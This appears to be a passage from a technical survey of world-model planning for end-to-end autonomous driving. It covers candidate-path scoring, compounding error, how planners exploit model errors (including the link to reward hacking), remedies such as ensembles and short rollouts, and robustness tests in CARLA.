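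Zhu and colleagues consider the cross-entropy method too slow for driving, because each round has to wait for the results of the one before. Their world model takes 0.8 seconds to roll out 256 candidates, so ten rounds of that size would take 8 seconds. The time depends on the world model, however. SAFER, from Qu and colleagues, uses a related sampling method but plans in real time on a single graphics processor, because its world model predicts all the steps of a plan in one pass. *Tiresias* (2026), which tests planning from language instructions, reports a similar trade-off between covering more candidates and the computation needed to roll them out. Its planner saves time by running the world model on only some of the proposed paths.

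### Planning towards a known goal

Zhu and colleagues used a fixed set of candidates to test a world model on its own, without any driving policy. Their AD-E2E-JEPA, from September 2026, learned to predict the features of future camera images from up to 70 hours of recorded driving. In each test scene, it received two seconds of images from the front camera, plus the image that the camera recorded four seconds later, which served as the goal. It then rolled out every candidate path in eight half-second steps and selected the path with the lowest

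cost = ‖z − ẑ‖²

where z stands for the features of the goal image and ẑ for the predicted features at the end of the path.

The goals were 20 metres away on average. The table gives results for 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. The "human path ranked first" column comes from a separate check, in which the researchers added the human driver's actual path to the candidates.

| Candidates | Planning time | Average distance from goal | Human path ranked first | NAVSIM score (version 2) |
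|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.8 s | 4.0 m | 53.8% | 67.3 |
| 1,024 | 2.5 s | 3.2 m | 36.3% | 70.5 |
| 8,192 | 18.2 s | 2.8 m | 15.3% | 72.9 |

Using 8,192 candidates instead of 256 reduced the error by 30% but took 23 times as long. The model ranked the human path first less often in the larger sets, probably because they contain many nearly identical paths. Most of the error was in how far the car travelled. With 256 candidates, the chosen path was off by 3.6 metres lengthwise and 1.1 metres sideways.

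Two earlier models of the same type, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, were about as accurate on a sample of 100 scenes but needed more than 90 seconds per scene. A third, LeWM, took 0.7 seconds but ended 14.6 metres from the goal, so it was of little use. Training AD-E2E-JEPA on its own multi-step predictions reduced its error from 6.2 to 4.0 metres.

The experiment gives the planner a photograph of where the human driver was four seconds later, which a car on the road would not have. The photograph also reveals much of the answer, because it shows how far the human drove and where the surrounding traffic went. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the model can work out which path leads to a known result, but not of whether it can decide where to go. To decide that, the planner would need a goal it could know in advance, such as a point on the route, and a way to judge the traffic.

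The cost function also has no safety term and compares only the end of each path with the goal, so it doesn't penalise collisions on the way. With 256 candidates, the chosen path left the drivable area in 18% of scenes. Without the safety multipliers, the NAVSIM score would be 84.1 instead of 67.3. Zhu and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human drivers, starting from the same image encoder and compression network. It scored 85.4 without any goal image, well above the best result from search.

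### Learning to score plans

*End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WoTE, which replaces the goal image with a learned score. WoTE starts with 256 typical paths, and a network adjusts each one to fit the current scene. The system compresses a bird's-eye view from cameras and lidar into a small grid of features. For each path, the world model predicts this grid two and four seconds ahead, and a reward network scores the results.

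Recordings show the outcome of only one path per scene, so Li, Wang and colleagues used nuPlan, a simple traffic simulator, to calculate what the bird's-eye view would look like after each of the 256 paths. The simulator's rules also graded every path on the five NAVSIM measures. Written so that higher is better, the final score is

score = 0.1 ln(IM) + 0.5 ln(NC) + 0.5 ln(DAC) + ln(5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP)

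IM is the path's predicted similarity to the one a human driver would take, and the other terms are predictions of the NAVSIM measures. If the predicted chance of avoiding a collision (NC) is close to zero, its logarithm is a very large negative number, so no amount of progress can offset it.

A planner that output a single path scored 81.0 on NAVSIM. Choosing among candidate paths based on the current scene alone raised the score to 83.2, and adding the world model's predicted futures raised it to 85.6. After longer training, the full system reached 88.3. It took 18.7 milliseconds per decision, only 1.5 more than with 64 candidates.

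These gains are partly due to WoTE learning to predict the same measures that NAVSIM uses for its score. On Bench2Drive, where the planner has to keep replanning, WoTE scored 61.7, compared with 59.9 for TCP, the planner it builds on. Its success rate was 31.4%, compared with 30.0% for TCP, a difference of three routes out of 220 that could easily be chance.

ActWorld-JEPA, from Song and colleagues, limits how much the predicted future can affect the choice. An ordinary planner proposes 32 paths and scores them, and the world model then adjusts each score:

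new score = old score + λ × confidence × correction

The confidence is between 0 and 1 and the correction between −1 and 1, so a bad prediction can change a score by at most λ. The system scored 94.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, close to the human level, but the researchers tuned its final selection step using overall results from the test set, so the score may be too high.

### Predicting what could go wrong

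RaWMPC predicts specific dangers and adds them to the cost of a plan. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a planner that compares ten sequences of steering, throttle and brake commands, each ten steps long. For every predicted state, the system estimates the car's position and the probability of events such as hitting a pedestrian or leaving the lane. It selects the sequence with the lowest

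cost = Σₖ ηₖ × (−Dₖ + Σⱼ λⱼEₖⱼ)

where Dₖ is the progress towards the target in step k and Eₖⱼ is the probability of event j. The weights λⱼ are 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for breaking a traffic sign's rule and 30 for a collision. If distances are in metres, a 10% risk of a collision in a step cancels out 3 metres of progress.

The factor ηₖ halves with each step, from 1 to ⅛, and then stays there. A collision predicted with certainty in the fifth step therefore adds only 3.75 to the cost, compared with 30 in the first. The researchers discount later steps because those predictions are less certain, but the discount applies even when the model gives a crash a probability of 1.

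RaWMPC learned to drive in CARLA without copying an expert's actions. During training, it sometimes deliberately carried out plans that its world model rated among the worst, so that the model could learn what a crash looks like. A separate network then learned to propose plans that the world model rated highly. On Bench2Drive, RaWMPC scored 88.3 and succeeded on 70.5% of routes, close to the leading imitation learners and far ahead of Raw2Drive, which scored 71.4 and succeeded on 50.2%.

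The researchers also tested simpler versions of the system.

| Version | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full RaWMPC, ten steps ahead | 88.3 | 70.5% |
| Fifteen steps ahead | 82.3 | 62.4% |
| Five steps ahead | 75.0 | 49.5% |
| One step ahead | 57.9 | 28.6% |
| Policy from reinforcement learning, no search | 73.6 | 51.9% |
| Proposal network alone, no search | 61.4 | 31.0% |

Removing the comparison of plans lowered the driving score by 27 points. That overstates the value of planning, because the proposal network only has to supply some good options for the world model to choose from. The policy trained by reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, and RaWMPC scored 15 points higher. That policy did slightly better than Raw2Drive, so it was not an unusually weak baseline. Looking further ahead helped up to ten steps, but performance dropped at fifteen, which Sun, Xue and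 colleagues attribute to accumulated prediction errors.

### Checking a language model's proposals

A large language model can also propose the plans. It may correctly suggest slowing down near a school, but it can't reliably calculate whether the car will stop in time. In *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the language model DeepSeek V3.2 chooses one of seven manoeuvres, such as speeding up or changing lanes. Each manoeuvre comes in three or four strengths, and a world model similar to an RSSM predicts the next second of driving for each strength.

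A hand-written formula then picks the safest version. If d is the smallest predicted distance to another road user, in metres, the cost is

cost = 100 (only if d < 3) + max(0, 8 − d)² + lane penalty

A gentle lane change that leaves 5 metres scores 9, while a fast one that leaves 2.5 metres scores about 130, not counting any lane penalty (lower is better). The formula does not include progress, so progress depends on the language model choosing the right manoeuvre. The software reports the result of the check to the language model at the next step.

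In 1,000 CARLA drives, adding the world model raised the average share of the route completed from 61% to 80%, and the share of drives that reached the goal from 30% to 51%. Hard braking fell from 207 events per route to 25. The collision rate fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, but this is a change from four drives to two, which is weak evidence about safety. The world model also sent warnings to the program that controls the car. Without these warnings, the program drove more cautiously, so some of the progress may come from them rather than from comparing plans.

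The test also favoured the software because CARLA supplied exact positions and paused until each decision was made, so the language model's response time didn't matter. A one-second prediction is too short to judge a manoeuvre such as passing a van.

### The case for planning at the moment of decision

The argument for comparing plans while driving has three premises:

1. The planner can weigh risk against progress explicitly.
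2. Engineers can inspect its decisions.
3. It can adapt to situations that a policy never practised.

If these are true, planning should be safer and easier to correct than a policy that outputs a single action.

When a planner weighs risk explicitly, as in the van example, designers can make the car more cautious by changing λ, whereas a policy would usually need new training. But someone still has to decide how to score the plans. WoTE's score comes from a simulator's rules and human driving, while RaWMPC and Reason–Imagine–Act use numbers that their designers chose. The problems that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards can therefore affect planning too.

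The planner also needs good risk estimates. RaWMPC predicted 99% of collisions with pedestrians, but only 52% of its pedestrian alarms were correct. For vehicles, it predicted 84% of collisions, and 62% of its alarms were correct. Sun, Xue and colleagues argue that false alarms are better than missed dangers. That is reasonable, but unnecessary braking can also cause accidents.

Using the world model's uncertainty to measure risk may not help. *Learning from World Feedback* reports that penalising uncertain predictions in model predictive control raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%.

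A planner's choices are easiest to inspect when the model predicts things that people can understand. In one of RaWMPC's test scenes, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The system predicts that going straight will hit the pedestrian, swerving left will hit an oncoming car and swerving right will put the car on the pavement, so it slows down and stops. An engineer can check each of these predictions. With AD-E2E-JEPA, the engineer sees only a distance between two lists of features, which explains very little. A readable prediction shows why the planner made its choice, but it may still be wrong.

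There is some evidence that planning helps in new situations. Sun, Xue and colleagues trained four systems with and without rainy scenes and tested them all in rain. Leaving rain out of training lowered driving scores by 23% for RaWMPC and 22% for WoTE, which both compare predicted futures, and by 32% for LAW and 35% for SimLingo, which don't. But the systems differ in many other ways, and RaWMPC succeeded on only 11% of routes after training in sunshine alone.

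Computing time limits how quickly a planner can respond. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 12 metres while AD-E2E-JEPA compares 256 paths, and 273 metres while it compares 8,192. The car travels less than 30 centimetres in WoTE's 18.7 milliseconds, so a compact model can avoid most of this delay. Both models were timed on powerful data-centre processors, and the computer in a car may be slower.

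The planner also relies on predictions about actions that nobody took, which is a harder problem. AD-E2E-JEPA may compare thousands of paths with no recorded outcome in a single scene. WoTE fills in the missing outcomes with a simulator. RaWMPC tries dangerous actions in CARLA, so its predictions about them depend on how realistically CARLA simulates the consequences. Its driving score fell from 88.3 to 83.9 when it was trained without deliberately choosing bad plans.

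## How planning exploits errors in the model

Some of a planner's predictions about paths that nobody has driven will be wrong. An error in a single prediction, an error that grows over a rollout and an error that changes which plan the car follows are separate problems, although papers often treat them all as "model error". A remedy for one may do little for the others.

### Three kinds of failure

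If a world model overestimates an oncoming car's braking by 0.5 metres per second squared, its prediction of the car's position will be off by about 2.5 millimetres after a tenth of a second. The training loss of most world models measures this one-step prediction error.

The model bases its next prediction on that slightly wrong state and makes the same mistake again. After four seconds, the predicted car is 4 metres from the real one. This growth in error is called compounding error, and it occurs in any rollout, even if the planner has only one plan.

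Model exploitation only happens when the planner chooses between actions. If the model misplaces a car so that pulling out looks safer than it is, but the score for waiting doesn't change, the planner becomes more likely to pull out. This can happen even in a short rollout. A model can be accurate about 255 of 256 paths and have a low average error, but if it badly overrates the remaining path, the planner may well drive it.

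### How fast errors add up

The standard result on compounding error is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far the return that a model predicts for a policy, V̂, can be from the return the policy really earns on average, V. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it as

|V − V̂| ≤ εR ÷ (1 − γ) + γεT ÷ (2(1 − γ)²)

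for rewards between 0 and 1. Here εR is the model's largest error in the expected reward for one step. The other error, εT, compares the real and predicted probabilities of every possible next state and adds up the differences. If the model moves 1% of the probability from the right outcomes to wrong ones, εT is 0.02, because 1% is missing in one place and 1% is surplus in another.

The effective horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The second term grows with the square of this horizon, for much the same reason that mistakes in behaviour cloning can grow quadratically.

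For a drive of exactly H steps without discounting, the bound becomes

|V − V̂| ≤ εR × H + εT × H(H − 1) ÷ 4

Lobel and Parr also prove a tighter version, which no one can improve without further assumptions:

|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1 − εR) × (2 ÷ εT) × (1 − (1 − εT/2)ᴴ)

The table applies to a model that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, at ten steps a second.

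| Length | Highest possible return | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps (1.5 seconds) | 15 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 600 steps (1 minute) | 600 | 1,797 | 500 |

Over 1.5 seconds, the prediction can be wrong by about 7% of the highest possible return. Over a minute, the standard bound on the error is three times the highest possible return, so it gives no information. Its proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability that the real and predicted distributions still have in common. At least 99% of the overlap remains after each step, so after t steps it is at least 0.99ᵗ.

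Even the tight bound allows an error of 500 out of 600, and a simple case reaches it. Suppose the car earns 1 point per step until it crashes, and the model leaves out a 1% risk of crashing at each step. The model predicts a return of 600 for the minute, while the true average is about 100.

The lemma applies to a single policy fixed in advance. If the software instead searches for the policy that performs best in the model, that policy's real performance can fall short of the best possible by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's performance and underestimate that of the better one.

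These numbers are difficult to apply to a real driving model. The lemma uses the largest error in any situation, but tests on recordings usually measure the average error in the situations that drivers met. The lemma also treats all wrong outcomes alike. A model that confidently places a car 10 centimetres from its true position has the maximum εT of 2, though this error would change few planners' choices. The lemma is more useful for showing how quickly the possible error grows with the horizon.

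### Why choosing makes errors worse

Suppose 256 candidate paths are equally good, and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each path's score is then right on average. But the planner picks the path with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. That score is too high by about 2.8 points on average, and with 8,192 candidates the figure rises to about 3.8.

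This is the optimiser's curse. When the paths are equally good, the planner overestimates the score of the path it chooses, but the choice is no worse for it. The curse does harm when the model predicts some paths more accurately than others. Suppose one familiar path has a true score of 3, which the model predicts exactly, while 255 unusual paths have true scores of 1 and errors like those above. The model will almost certainly predict a score above 3 for at least one unusual path, so the planner will nearly always choose a path that is 2 points worse than the familiar one.

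Qu and colleagues prove two general results in their work on the SAFER planner. First, if the model is unbiased about each fixed candidate path, it overestimates the chosen path on average by at least as much as the planner loses on average by not choosing the best one. Second, the loss in any single decision is at most the sum of the model's absolute errors on the chosen and best paths. In the example, the loss of 2 points comes entirely from errors about the chosen path, and accuracy on the hundreds of other candidates makes no difference.

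The model's errors on real candidate paths are rarely independent. Two paths that differ by 20 centimetres lead to almost the same predicted scene, so the model tends to make the same mistake about both. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected overestimate is 2.8 × √(1 − ρ), or 0.9 for a correlation of 0.9. The overestimate shrinks because the error that all paths share changes every score equally and so doesn't affect the choice. If the 256 paths instead form 16 groups of near-copies, the planner is in effect choosing among 16 options, and the overestimate is about 1.8.

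Correlated errors can also make exploitation harder to notice. If the model wrongly predicts that the oncoming driver will brake, it overrates every path that pulls out and none that waits. Dozens of paths then score well and seem to confirm each other, though their high scores share the same error. Search methods that draw new candidates near the best earlier ones, such as the cross-entropy method, will add more paths of the same kind.

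### An early example from driving

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, 2019) showed how severely planning can exploit a model's errors. Their data came from cameras above a stretch of Interstate 80 in California, which recorded 5,596 cars in 45 minutes. They trained a world model to predict an overhead view of the traffic around a car, given the car's acceleration and steering. They then trained a policy inside the model to keep the car in its lane and at a distance from other cars.

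The policy had no way to try anything on the road, so nothing corrected the model when it was too optimistic. Henaff and colleagues therefore trained another policy with an extra cost for uncertainty:

cost = Σ [C(ŝ) + λU(ŝ)]

where C is the driving cost of each predicted state and U measures the model's uncertainty about it. To calculate U, they repeated each prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called dropout, and added up the variances of the results. In familiar situations the predictions hardly change, but where the model has little data they can differ widely.

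| Policy | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty | Average distance | Reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the uncertainty cost | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| With the uncertainty cost | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

The policy without the uncertainty cost looked more than twice as good inside the model but failed every test. A car that held its speed and direction reached the end of the road 16% of the time. The policy had found actions that the model predicted would be safe, although the data gave no basis for that prediction.

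The other cars in the test replayed their recorded movements and did not avoid the car under test, which probably made the task harder. But both policies faced the same traffic, so this can't explain the difference between them.

An uncertainty cost also keeps the policy close to the recorded driving, so it can discourage a necessary manoeuvre just because it is rare. An emergency swerve is unusual in ordinary traffic, so the model will probably be uncertain about it. This may be one reason penalising uncertainty raised the collision rate in *Learning from World Feedback*.

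### A proof that exploitation is hard to avoid

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, gives model exploitation a formal definition. Let J(π) be the return that a policy π really earns on average, and Ĵ(π) the return it earns in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

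In other words, the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order. A model can predict returns inaccurately without making this mistake. In the first van example, waiting earned 72 and pulling out earned 58.4, because pulling out carried a 2% risk of a crash. A model that puts the risk at 1% predicts 69.2 for pulling out, which is 10.8 too high but still below the return for waiting. A model that puts the risk at 0.5% predicts 74.6, so it ranks pulling out above waiting.

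The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless ranking the policies by return gives exactly the same order in the model as in reality. The only other exception is when all policies earn the same return, either in reality or in the model.

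The proof considers how small changes to a policy affect its real and predicted returns. If a change raises one return and lowers the other, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two returns must rise and fall together there. Because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the model must rank them all correctly.

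The last step matters most because it extends the theorem to sets that contain only policies close to the best one. A model that misranks policies anywhere also misranks some of the good ones, so its errors are not confined to terrible policies that no one would use.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a misranked pair exists. The pair may differ by a trivial amount, and a planner may never have to choose between them. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

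### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the reward that designers wrote but does badly at what they wanted. For example, a car might sit through green lights because it is rewarded for waiting. Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in 2022 as occurring when two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts that definition by replacing the reward functions with models.

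The paper shows that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking. If the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, one can construct a false reward that misranks them in the real environment by rewarding the situations and actions that occur more often under the worse policy. Even with a perfect reward, a planner that uses a faulty model can therefore choose as badly as one that has an accurate model but a faulty reward.

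A planner can't exploit a world model's mistakes about traffic if the reward depends only on which pedal the policy presses. Suppose one reward function gives points only for pressing the throttle and another only for pressing the brake. They rank a policy that always accelerates and one that always brakes in opposite orders, but no mistake about traffic can change either ranking.

Correcting the reward, as Knox and colleagues recommend, is therefore not enough when the planner uses a learned model, because errors in the model must be corrected too.

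### The safe horizon

Because some misranking is nearly unavoidable, the paper also asks when it must be small. It calls a model ε-exploitable if one policy is better by more than ε in reality while the other is better by more than ε in the model. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, which is half of εT. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the model cannot be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is no longer than

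H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε ÷ δ)] ÷ 2

This safe horizon follows from Lobel and Parr's tight bound. Suppose designers will accept reversals of up to 1 point (ε), the most that a single step can earn. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability (δ), the safe horizon is (2 + √400) ÷ 2 = 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds at ten steps a second. If it misplaces at most 0.01%, the safe horizon is 101 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long. The paper's rule of thumb is that the horizon should stay below √(ε ÷ δ).

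SAFER uses a discount factor of γ = 0.985, which gives an effective horizon of 67 steps. With rewards from 0 to 1 and the same tolerance, a model would meet the guarantee only if it misplaced at most 0.023% of the probability in any situation. SAFER rolls out only 16 steps and then uses a learned estimate of the remaining return. The short rollout limits compounding error in the model, but errors in the estimate can still lead to poor plans.

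The guarantee is tight in the worst case and very loose otherwise. In one example with three states, two models differed by up to 81% of the probability, and the bound allowed reversals of up to 8.79 points, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. Another pair differed by at most 64%, yet its largest reversal was 4.35. Where the errors fall can matter more than how large they are, so a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a safer planner.

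The results assume a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that always has access to the exact state. They also assume that the model's rewards are correct and that only its predictions of the next state can be wrong. Driving doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, because steering is continuous, pedestrians can be hidden, and most latent models also have to learn the reward. The paper leaves continuous and partly hidden environments for later work.

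The theorem also doesn't cover planners that choose from a fixed list. A list of 256 paths contains no open subset, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model misranks any of them, but the paper found no general conditions that would rule out misranking. The theorem is good reason to expect exploitation in driving, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the problem.

### What the remedies cost

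One common remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained on different random samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. This distinguishes a lack of data from real unpredictability. If an oncoming driver brakes half the time, each model can learn to predict a 50% chance of braking, and their agreement shows that more data wouldn't help.

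Suppose five models score waiting behind the van at 20, 21, 19, 20 and 20, and swerving onto the pavement at 35, 10, 40, 15 and 30. Swerving has the higher average, 26 against 20, but its standard deviation is 11.6, against 0.6 for waiting. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, waiting scores higher, 19.4 against 14.4.

Running five models takes about five times the computation of running one. Dropout avoids training several networks but still needs repeated predictions. SAFER estimates later returns with five small output networks on top of shared features, which takes less computation than running five full networks. It averages their estimates without penalising disagreement, and because the output networks share features, they can make the same mistakes.

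Another remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from recorded states. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) combines this with an ensemble in a method called MBPO, which trains the policy on many rollouts of a few steps each. At each predicted step, MBPO picks one model from the ensemble at random, so the policy can't rely for long on the errors of a single model.

The MBPO tests used simulated robots. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps in the simulator as SAC, a standard method without a model, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts provided much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but worse for training, and at 500 steps the errors prevented effective learning. The model's predicted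 returns for the hopping robot closely followed the actual returns, so the policy did not seem to be exploiting the model.

Janner and colleagues first derived a bound that assumes the model becomes much less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Under this bound, the best rollout length is zero steps, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how quickly accuracy fell, and found that it fell more slowly when the model had more training data. If the measured error is low enough, short rollouts give a better bound than none.

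A short rollout leaves out later consequences. A critic has to estimate those, as in Think2Drive, so some of the risk shifts from exploiting errors in the model to exploiting errors in the critic. Henaff and colleagues found that their driving policies improved markedly with longer rollouts. They applied their uncertainty cost at every step, so a longer rollout also discouraged actions that would lead to unfamiliar situations later.

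The best rollout length may also vary between situations. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting its rollouts to match. This makes sense for driving, because an empty motorway is predictable for much longer than a crowded junction, but it requires a good estimate of the model's reliability.

Collecting new data as the policy drives addresses the model errors that planning exploits. If the model overrates a manoeuvre, the policy will try it, and training on the recorded result will correct the model. However, the attempt may cause a crash.

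### Collecting failures in advance

SAFER, from November 2026, tries to obtain these data without making the planner fail first. Qu and colleagues argue that a planner can hardly drive better than the drivers who produced the model's data if it stays within the model's coverage, meaning the situations and actions in those data. They also argue that the model's errors will mislead a planner that looks beyond this coverage for something better, so they widen the coverage before the planner starts to drive.

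They collected failures mainly by running 13 half-trained versions of a reinforcement learning policy with random disturbances to the steering and pedals. They also made a competent policy brake late, but only when it could still have stopped in time. This produced 22 million steps in CARLA, or about 613 hours of driving, with 30,566 collisions. At every step, an expert policy with privileged information labelled what the car should have done and how good its situation was. The model therefore learned the consequences of mistakes, and an imitation policy learned how to recover from them.

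The planner gives each candidate a score, which in simplified form is

score = predicted return − 50 × average collision risk

The risk at each of the 16 predicted steps is the probability that a collision has happened by then. If a collision is certain from the first step, the penalty is 50 points, about as much as the whole return of a good plan. If it is certain only at the last step, the penalty is 50 ÷ 16, or about 3 points, although the predicted return should fall too.

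Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so the risk predictor could have learned from the recordings that braking causes collisions, a form of causal confusion. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues made copies of the recorded actions with more braking and penalised the predictor whenever it rated a copy as riskier than the original. This rule is reasonable in most situations, but a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. They switched the rule off for later practice in MetaDrive, where the other traffic doesn't react.

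After this preparation, the planner drove a million steps in CARLA (almost 28 hours) while the model kept learning from the results. Half of each training batch came from the old data so that the model wouldn't forget it. The table shows the effect of each part of the system on 76 routes, with three runs of each. All versions used privileged information.

| Version | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
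|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no planning | 64.7 | 92.1% | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planning without the risk penalty | 62.0 | 96.5% | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Planning with the risk penalty | 70.2 | 97.8% | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Further practice, updating predicted states only | 71.9 | 95.9% | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Further practice, also updating reward and risk | 76.8 | 96.7% | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| Retraining with more pedestrian encounters | 80.1 | 95.0% | 16.0 | 5.5 |

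Planning with the model alone did not improve on the imitation policy. The car got further, but it ran red lights more than four times as often. We would expect this if the planner chose plans whose consequences the model underestimated, though the experiment doesn't prove that it did. The risk penalty and the full version of further practice each raised the driving score by a statistically significant amount.

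Further practice raised the driving score in the towns where the car practised but not in the two towns that provided no training data, so it widened the model's coverage only locally. Retraining with more pedestrian encounters made collisions rarer, but the car got stuck more often, and the net rise of 3.3 points in the driving score could be chance.

The collотected failures may matter more than the planner. Qu and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on the same recordings, including the additional pedestrian encounters, and it scored 82, with no statistically significant difference from SAFER. DreamerV3 hit pedestrians less often, 1.1 times per 100 kilometres against 5.5, even though only SAFER had practised further in CARLA. In MetaDrive tests where another car deliberately cut across the vehicle's path, SAFER crashed in 31% and DreamerV3 in 44%, but again only SAFER had practised further.

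The method's computing needs are moderate for a research system. Training took 66 hours and the further practice 41 hours, on at most two graphics processors, and each decision takes about 22 milliseconds. But the method also needs an expert that can judge any situation and a place where crashes are harmless. Qu and colleagues suggest a proving ground with a safety driver as the next step. Staging 30,000 collisions there would not be feasible, so most failures would still have to come from a simulator.

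### When the model is confident and wrong

Qu and colleagues tested SAFER's risk predictor on collisions from its training recordings. From one second before impact, it gave at least 95% of the collisions a probability above one half. It raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions from uneventful driving.

Its warnings were much weaker before the final system's own collisions. The car had 68 collisions while moving in 228 test drives. In at least half of them, the predicted probability of a collision was below 2% right up to impact. It exceeded 50% at any point in the last 1.6 seconds in only about 1 collision in 20.

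This difference is partly a result of planning. If the predictor recognises 95 of 100 possible collisions and the planner avoids those 95, any collision that still happens will be one the predictor rated as low risk. The predictor was still useful. It flagged the imitation policy's plan as dangerous 315 times, and the planner nearly always switched to one the predictor rated as safe. In 92% of those cases, no collision followed within three seconds. But a low predicted risk is weaker evidence of safety when the planner has searched for it than when the plan was chosen in advance.

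The predicted risk tended to be slightly higher before collisions than during uneventful driving, where it never reached 4%. Engineers could therefore set the alarm at 4% instead of 50%, but at any given moment before the impact, the predicted risk would still be below 4% in at least half of the collisions.

Making the planner more cautious doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier table of plans, the car waited at λ = 2,000 because pulling out carried a 4% risk of a collision. If the model estimates that risk at 0.1%, pulling out scores 28 and waiting scores 3. Designers would have to raise λ above 27,000 to make the car wait, and the planner would then reject almost any manoeuvre with even a small predicted risk.

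An uncertainty penalty helps only if the model's uncertainty is high where it is wrong. Henaff and colleagues note that methods like dropout can underestimate uncertainty. An ensemble can fail in the same way, because its members learn from the same recordings. If every oncoming driver in the recordings braked when a car pulled out, all the members may predict braking with near certainty, and the penalty will be small even when a real driver would not brake.

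In that case, the data must include a driver who doesn't brake. Further practice in CARLA can add such examples only if CARLA's drivers sometimes fail to brake.

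## Robustness to unfamiliar situations in CARLA

Practice in CARLA prepares a planner only for what CARLA contains. To find out how driving software copes with anything else, researchers train it under one set of conditions and test it under another. Robustness is the share of its performance that the software keeps after a stated change:

robustness = score after the change ÷ score before it

Anyone claiming that a driving system is robust therefore has to say what change it is robust to. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), for example, robustness means closed-loop performance in CARLA when the camera, the lidar or both are faulty. A system could score as well with faulty sensors as with working ones and still fail at a roundabout if its training included none.

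### Four kinds of change

In the notation used earlier, s is the state, x the observation and a the action, and s′ is the state that follows.

| Change | What differs from training | Example with the parked van |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | p(x ∣ s), the images that a situation produces | Hay bales lie where the van would be |
| Road layout | p(s), the situations that the car meets | The van stands at the exit of a roundabout |
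| Other road users' behaviour | p(s′ ∣ s, a), what follows an action | The oncoming driver speeds up when the car pulls out |
| Required manoeuvre | The best action in s | A second van blocks the other lane, so the car has to stop and wait |

These changes affect different parts of a planner with a latent dynamics model. Unfamiliar appearance mainly affects the encoder, while unfamiliar behaviour makes the predictor wrong. A new manoeuvre may be missing from the candidate plans even if the model would predict its outcome correctly. The changes often overlap. A deer, for instance, differs from a pedestrian in both shape and movement.

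### Why a new town is a weak test

CARLA's first benchmark and the main test of MILE both used a new town and new weather, which change the background more than the task. A policy that learned to change lanes whenever it detects a construction sign can do so in any town where the sign appears. Bench2Drive uses the same scenario types for training and testing, so *DeepSight*'s results on it don't show how a latent world model would handle a new type of scenario.

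*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) reports results for two imitation learners, LbC and DIM, trained in CARLA's Town01. Both succeeded on almost 100% of drives in Town02. But at roundabouts, which they had never encountered in training, LbC succeeded on 8% of drives and DIM on 20%.

A new town can still be hard if its roads are different enough. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained DreamerV3-style agents in two towns and tested them in two others, with no other traffic and the same weather throughout. Their best version succeeded on 85.6% of drives in Town04 but only 36.6% in Town03. For this version, they trained the world model to predict the general content of future images and discouraged it from using features that identify the training town. Either addition alone did worse than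 the two together. However, the policy received no route directions, which may have caused some failures at junctions.

### Fail2Drive

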